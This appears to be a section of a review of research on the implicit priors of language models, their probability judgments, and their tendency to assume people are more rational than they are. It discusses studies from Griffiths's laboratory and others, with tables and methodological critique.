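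The last experiment concerned events for which no human prior was available. GPT-4 was given the year in which a first stage was complete, such as human-level AI, and predicted the year of a second stage, such as superhuman AI. Its median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. These dates depend heavily on the design. The researchers drew each new first-stage year uniformly between 2024 and the previous answer, which makes sense for a man's age but is arbitrary for AI. If GPT-4 had simply added nine years to each year it was given, its answers would have averaged 2042 in the long run, because the first-stage years would have averaged 2033, halfway between 2024 and 2042. The predicted dates could therefore reflect a belief about the gap between the stages rather than about the date of the second stage.

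### A chain can settle on a false prior

Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to coin flips. They showed GPT-4 the outcome of 10 flips, asked it to predict the number of heads in another 100, and used its prediction as the coin's bias for the next 10 flips. By the twelfth round, most predictions were near 0 or 100 heads. Answers in chains of human participants had drifted the same way, and they concluded that GPT-4 shares a human prior in favor of extreme proportions.

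Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model with no such prior can produce the same result. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it has seen, answering 70 after 7 heads in 10. Chance then moves the proportion up or down in each round, and once all 10 flips come up the same, the chain is stuck. A chain that starts at 30% heads will end at all heads 30% of the time. A chain that samples from a posterior ends with the same distribution wherever it starts, so varying the starting point is a simple test.

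GPT-4o mini failed this test, and its final answers depended on the starting point much as the formula for simple repetition predicts. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every start, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed, but their priors centered on fair coins. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so they have not shown that its result was false, but that result needs this check before anyone treats it as a prior. In the life-expectancy task, all six models they tested settled on similar distributions from every start.

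In the laboratory's newest method, researchers read the probability a model gives each possible answer, so they don't need random draws or a chain. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) write Bayes' rule in logarithms, so that the log-ratio between the probabilities of two answers equals their log-ratio in the prior, plus a term for the evidence in the prompt, plus noise. They first asked small open models which alphabet shift had produced a string of random letters, a question with no right answer. Gemma 3 4B strongly favored one small shift, perhaps because Julius Caesar's famous cipher used a shift of 3.

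They then used questions about social groups that didn't give enough information to answer, so the correct response was "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores on disability and religion, but for different reasons. On disability, it seldom favored "unknown" and gave substantial probability to answers both for and against the stereotype. On religion, it mostly favored "unknown", and the remaining probability went mostly to answers that fit the stereotype.

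None of these prompts contained evidence, so the estimated prior is just the average of the observed log-ratios, shrunk slightly toward zero. The Bayesian method will matter more once prompts contain evidence that the researchers have to separate from the prior. Cheng and colleagues describe the prior as a summary of behavior and do not claim that the network stores it.

### When a prior does harm

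A prior is useful when evidence is weak, but it can cause errors when the evidence is conclusive. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count letters. It counted 30 letters correctly, but it also answered 30 when there were 29. In text, 30 is more than four times as common as 29.

Bayes' rule may explain this. It says that the probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). In counting, only one answer is consistent with the input, so P(output) should not matter. But a network's likelihoods are imprecise. Suppose that when the input has 29 letters, they favor 29 over 30 by 3 to 2. If 30 is four times as probable beforehand, the combined odds favor 30 by 8 to 3.

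Larger numbers are both rarer and harder to count to, so the researchers also compared numbers with neighbors that are at most half as common. GPT-4 was much more accurate on the more common numbers. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, covers five models and eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. It put reversed word lists back in order with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not.

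Most of these tests asked for the answer directly. The researchers claim only that LLMs find improbable answers harder, and that they may still produce them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering. This model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

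In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of these errors in Llama 3 8B, a small open model. In one example, the model correctly decoded a cipher letter by letter as i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then gave the answer as "infield".

To estimate the prior, they asked the model to guess the decoded word before it saw the coded text. They then gave it the text and used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activity directly into scores for possible next tokens. In most layers, the scores correlated with the prior on either nearly every question or almost none, so the prior's influence seemed to be concentrated in certain layers.

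The researchers next tried to reduce that influence by adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, or by giving the model a small amount of further training, either throughout the network or in one layer. None of the answers used in the test appeared in that training.

| Accuracy of Llama 3 8B | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
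| Whole network trained further | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Best single layer trained further | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction is the clearest evidence that the model already had some of the information it needed, because it contains nothing about how to count or form acronyms. Further training is weaker evidence because it could have taught the model the tasks. Against that explanation, Zhang and colleagues found smaller gains on multiplication and on writing out a given number of letters, where they expected the prior to matter little, but this comparison is suggestive at best because three-digit multiplication may just be harder to learn. After training, the peaks at multiples of ten also disappeared, and counting accuracy fell steadily with length. Two attempts to remove the prior by directly editing the network's activity brought no significant improvement.

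### Reading probabilities from embeddings

If a model can represent the right word but write the wrong one, it might also represent better probabilities than it states. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for these probabilities in embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent text. They used questions about dice events, whose true probabilities are known, and paired each event with its complement, such as rolling a 5 and rolling anything but a 5. They used 1,728 pairs for training and 480 for testing, and their main model was Gemma-2-9b.

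They took the embedding of each question's last token from the final layer and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compressed each embedding to ten numbers. In alternate phases of training, the researchers flipped the sign of the first number, z, and required the autoencoder to produce the embedding of the complementary question instead. The log-odds of an event, log(p/(1 − p)), also change sign when p becomes 1 − p, so they read z as log-odds and converted it to a probability:

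p = e^z / (1 + e^z).

The autoencoder never received the true probabilities or the ones in Gemma's answers. The researchers measured incoherence as |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|. The results for the 480 test pairs were as follows.

| Source of the probabilities | Mean incoherence | Correlation with truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated separately | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, each pair divided by its sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
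| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign flip | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Stated together after reasoning | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The probabilities recovered by the autoencoder were far more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its sum made them more coherent than the recovered ones. The remaining incoherence of 0.002 is what a single pair would produce if Gemma had answered 0 to both questions, since such a pair cannot be rescaled. Zhu and colleagues report no significant difference in coherence between the recovered and rescaled probabilities, although the confidence intervals they give do not overlap. Asking about both events together and letting Gemma reason first worked better still, so the autoencoder has little practical value for getting good probabilities from a model.

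The measure of incoherence also mixes noise with bias. Gemma answered at a temperature of 1, so each stated probability was partly random, and taking the absolute value prevents errors in opposite directions from canceling out. If its answers had scattered around coherent values with a standard deviation of 0.12, the mean incoherence would still have been about 0.135. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this kind of error for complementary events, whose judged probabilities should sum to 1 on average. The software computes the embedding before it samples an answer, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding the noise that sampling adds. Averaging repeated answers to each question would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

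The experiment shows that Gemma's embeddings contain information about probability that a method can find without being given any probabilities. The sign flip was essential, because without it none of the ten numbers clearly separated an event from its complement. But the recovered values correlated with the stated ones at 0.90, so the method may mostly be reading the answer that Gemma was about to give. Values recovered from one earlier layer may be more accurate than the stated answers. They correlated with the truth at 0.89 on the training questions, against 0.80 for the stated answers, but this layer was the best of nine and the researchers did not report a result for it on the test questions.

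Nothing in the training determines whether a positive z means "likely" or "unlikely", and in the earlier layers the recovered values fell as the true probability rose. Someone who applied the method to events with unknown probabilities would need another way to settle the direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method reduced the mean incoherence of the probabilities from 0.24 to 0.07, but the recovered probabilities were less accurate than the ones the model stated. Zhu and colleagues have not yet changed z inside a model to see whether its answer changes, a test that would show whether the model uses this information when it states a probability.

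## Whether language models expect people to be more rational than they are

Griffiths's laboratory has also studied what language models assume about people. Cognitive scientists distinguish two uses for such assumptions. Forward modeling uses someone's options and goals to predict their choices, while inverse modeling uses their choices to infer their preferences. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), including Griffiths, tested both in five models from 2024. They concluded that the models overestimate how rational people are, and that people make the same mistake about one another.

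### Predicting which gamble people will choose

The forward task used choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, and the dataset records the proportion of their answers that went to each gamble. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of the problems, excluding those that hid the probabilities or gave people no feedback.

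Their standard of rationality was expected value, the average payoff of a gamble, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the choice is between a sure $30 and a 50% chance of $70. The gamble has an expected value of $35, so someone who maximizes expected value will always take it. If only 40% of people take it, a prediction that everyone will has a squared error of (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, while a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.01.

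The researchers asked the models to predict one participant's choice, to estimate the percentage of people choosing each gamble, or to choose in a participant's place. With zero-shot prompting, which asks for the answer directly, GPT-4o's predictions for one participant had a correlation of 0.28 with expected value. With chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, its answers came close to expected value in all three tasks.

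| GPT-4o with chain-of-thought | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with human choices | Squared error against human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting one participant | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.164 |
| Predicting percentages | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.128 |
| Choosing in a participant's place | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.166 |

Human choices correlated with expected value at 0.48. Stronger models' predictions of these choices correlated more closely with expected value. When the models reasoned before predicting one participant's choices, the correlation was 0.57 for Llama 3 8B, 0.80 for Llama 3 70B and 0.93 for GPT-4-Turbo.

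The gap can be read as a rate of disagreement, because the squared error between two sets of all-or-nothing answers is the share of problems on which they differ. GPT-4o's predictions for one participant differed from expected value on 2.8% of problems. The human figures are consistent with counting only the majority's choice in each problem. If they were calculated that way, the majority went against expected value on about 26% of problems, and GPT-4o can have correctly predicted at most about one in nine of those choices.

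### How much of this is a belief about people?

The prompt may have encouraged the result. It included the statement that people choose between the gambles "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to use expected value. It also included the rule that participants would receive a bonus of 10% of their winnings, or nothing if they lost money. Under that rule, the gamble with the higher expected value does not always give the higher average bonus. For example, a coin flip between winning $70 and losing $50 has an expected value of $10, which is less than a sure $20, but its average bonus is $3.50, compared with $2 for the sure $20. Some of the human choices that count as irrational may therefore have been sensible. Even without the bonus rule, someone who prefers a sure $30 to a 50% chance of $70 may dislike risk, which standard economic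 theory allows.

GPT-4o also predicted people better when it reasoned, with its correlation with human choices rising from 0.48 with zero-shot prompting to 0.61 with chain-of-thought. All-or-nothing answers can never exactly match the proportions of people choosing each option. If those proportions follow a bell curve around one half, even a predictor that always named the majority's choice would correlate with them at only about 0.80. Squared error penalizes all-or-nothing answers even more. The published figures imply that guessing 50% for every problem would have given an error of about 0.05, lower than any of the models achieved.

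The percentage task removes this limitation because the model can give answers such as 60% or 40%. GPT-4o's squared error fell, but its estimates still correlated with expected value at 0.85, and their correlation with human choices did not improve. The scoring alone therefore does not explain why the model overestimates people's rationality.

A further test suggests that GPT-4o could have predicted human choices better than it did. When Liu and colleagues asked it to reason and then predict a monkey's choices, its answers correlated with real human choices at 0.63. Its predictions for men and women of various ages correlated at only 0.53 to 0.55.

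### Inferring what someone likes

For the inverse task, Liu and colleagues adapted an experiment that Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp published in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices that someone else had made between bags of candy, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one candy, X. Other participants did the same with sets of electric shocks.

Psychologists usually model such inferences with a noisy-rational choice rule, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

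P(choosing option j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ),

where U is the total value of the items in an option and the sum runs over all the options. Bayes' rule then turns the choice into evidence about the values. Suppose every other candy is worth 1, and X is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0. Someone who values X at 2 will choose it over candy A with probability e²/(e² + e), or 0.73, and someone who values it at 0 will do so with probability 0.27. After seeing that choice, an observer should give a probability of 0.73 to the higher value. For shocks, suppose every other shock is worth −1 and X is worth either 0 or −2.

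| Observed choice | Probability of the higher value, candies | Probability of the higher value, shocks |
|---|---|---|
| X, with no alternative | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X rather than A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| X rather than A and B together | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Giving up two candies for X is strong evidence that someone likes X. Accepting one shock to avoid two others is weaker evidence of preferring that particular shock, because most people would rather have one shock than two.

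GPT-4-Turbo could not rank 47 choices at once, so the researchers had each model compare all 1,081 possible pairs and ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won. GPT-4o's rankings after reasoning correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks, compared with only 0.65 and 0.51 with zero-shot prompting. People's rankings correlated with the Bayesian models' at 0.98 for candies and up to 0.93 for shocks. On shocks, GPT-4o's rankings were closer to people's than to those of the best Bayesian model, where the correlation was 0.74. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may use some of the same shortcuts as people.

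This task uses a weaker notion of rationality than the gambles do, because someone who follows the noisy rule often picks the worse option. Halving all the candy values in the example makes the person less reliable and changes the probabilities in the candy column to 0.50, 0.62 and 0.65, but their order stays the same. A ranking can therefore show that a model expects choices to reflect preferences, but not how reliably.

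Models that do well on simple, controlled problems may also do less well on real ones. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, a study from the same laboratory, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models how much to trust a recommendation from a stranger or someone close, who had more or less to gain. The judgments of models without built-in reasoning correlated with people's at over 0.9, while the correlations for reasoning models ranged from 0.64 to 0.87. On 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, the models' judgments correlated with a rational model of trust at below 0.2, though a prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives helped considerably.

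### Human behavior and human expectations

Jern and his coauthors had found that people treat others as almost perfectly rational when interpreting their choices. Liu and colleagues conclude from this and their own results that language models share people's expectations of one another, which differ from how people behave. They think this may explain why simulated people seem lifelike, since a human judge compares the simulation with how they expect people to behave, and both are more rational than people's actual behavior.

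That explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody in the study judged a simulation. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't ask people to predict how others would choose between the gambles. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves. But people in that study still predicted correctly whether others would lean towards caution or risk. GPT-4o's predictions for one participant hardly departed from expected value, so its predictions may be closer to risk-neutral than people's would be.

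Liu and colleagues propose training separate models to match human expectations and human behavior. A model that stands in for participants in an experiment or a policy trial should reproduce human errors. Otherwise, researchers who rely on it repeat the mistake of economists who designed policies for perfectly rational people. A model meant to meet people's expectations should not sacrifice quality to save effort the way people do.

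The division works less well for assistants, which need both good judgment and an accurate picture of their users. An assistant that assumes its user is rational will mistake a careless choice for a real preference, and may give advice the user can't follow. Joshua Peterson, a coauthor of the study, gives an example in Boston University's *CDS Assistant Professor Joshua Peterson Merges AI and Behavioral Science*. A retirement plan that maximizes expected returns is of little use to someone who will panic and sell when the market falls.

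### How newer models choose

Nobody seems to have repeated the choices13k predictions with the leading models of 2026. Most later studies ask models to choose for themselves rather than predict people's choices, although GPT-4o gave similar answers to both kinds of question.

In the closest study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people variations on three pairs of gambles. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with expected value at between 0.86 and 1. For leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was only 0.14, probably because gambles of this kind bring out human departures from expected value. No leading model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggested that training in mathematical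 reasoning was the main cause of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that models which think before answering are consistently more rational.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, seem at first to contradict this. They gave models classic psychology questions and found that answers about preferences became more human-like as models became newer or larger. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six such questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Answers to questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, became less human-like and more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

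The "advanced" models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models became common, so the two sets of results can both be right. Six well-known questions are also a small sample, and a model may have seen the usual human answers in training. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles to reduce that risk. The two teams that studied human-like choice suggest opposite roles for training on human ratings, though neither tested its suggestion. Bini and colleagues think it may give models human-like preferences, while Liu and colleagues think it may teach models what raters expect.

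Models also differ from people in ways other than excessive rationality. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), a study of lottery choices, GPT-4o and o1-mini avoided risk more than human participants did. A model that maximized expected value would be indifferent to risk. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) supports the original finding in a business setting, where simulated participants came closer than people to the most profitable orders and the best forecasts.

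A model can also make human-like choices in a different way than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4, to choose between standard and premium products. Describing the purchase as a treat rather than a routine errand made the average model more than twice as likely to choose the premium product. People's choices shift in the same direction. According to the theory the researchers tested, people's choices shift because they care more about quality and less about price when shopping for pleasure. The models showed both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and description.

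### Overestimating opponents

Games test more directly what a model expects from others. In "guess the number", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to, say, two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If they have all worked that out, the best choice is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10, so a player who expects perfect logic will usually lose.

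Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play 16 versions of the game against opponents described in the prompt. The models adjusted to their opponents, choosing higher numbers against first-year students than against game theorists. But they generally treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the models as often playing "too smart" and losing.

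The models' own reasoning was also imperfect. With two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose, but none of the models recognized this. The researchers also cite earlier work by others that found language models less sophisticated than people in a different game, which involves requests for money.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same kind of game, using records of real human players. The best models won 17% of their sessions, which is not necessarily poor play, since a win rate depends on the number of players. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, was one of these best models, while three newer GPT reasoning models won between 8% and 11%. Stronger reasoning did not always hurt, since Claude Opus 5 won 16%.

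### Making models predict people better

One remedy is to train models on what people do. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz trained a language model on choices13k in 2023, and Liu and colleagues report that it predicted choices roughly as well as machine-learning models built for that purpose. Binz and a larger group that included Griffiths later produced Centaur (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model trained further on data from psychology experiments.

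BehaviorBench shows a benefit and a drawback of such training. Its tests, which include economic games and personality questionnaires, measure how well a model predicts each person and how well it reproduces the spread of answers in a population. The leading general models' answers varied too little, with a standard deviation 0.53 to 0.70 times the human one, compared with 0.93 for Centaur. Centaur ranked second of 20 models at reproducing populations but eighteenth at predicting individuals. A researcher who needs a realistic range of participants might therefore choose Centaur, while a general model would be better for an assistant that has to anticipate one user.

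Huang and colleagues also trained two open models on about 650,000 examples of human behavior. The training improved the models' match with human populations by 46% to 63%, but improved their predictions of individuals by only 4% to 12%.

Griffiths's laboratory has also tried to change a model's choices by altering its internal activity. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) first measured the preferences of Gemma-2-9B through 3,000 choices between gambles. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a new random one replaced the other. If the model prefers one gamble to another by 3 to 1, this procedure will, in the long run, select it three times as often. They then found a direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with the preferred gambles. Adding activity in that direction made the model take more risks, and subtracting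 it made the model more cautious.

This method controls the model's own attitude to risk, which is not the same as improving its understanding of people. People tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain and avoid them when a gain is likely, and they do the reverse with losses. Making a model uniformly more or less risk-seeking cannot reproduce that pattern.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), including Griffiths, gave language models equations for how people revise their beliefs. One equation raises the prior and the likelihood in Bayes' rule to adjustable powers. Suppose a juror starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a defendant is guilty and hears evidence that favors guilt by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives a 0.5 probability of guilt. A juror who gives the prior too little weight, raising it to the power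 of one half, reaches 0.67.

In simulated trials based on historical London court records, large models could follow such equations when prompted. Small models needed extra training, which reduced their errors by 26.5% on settings they had not been trained on. The method lets a researcher choose which human bias to simulate. However, these tests measured how well the models followed the equations, so experiments with people are still needed to determine which equation fits a real juror.
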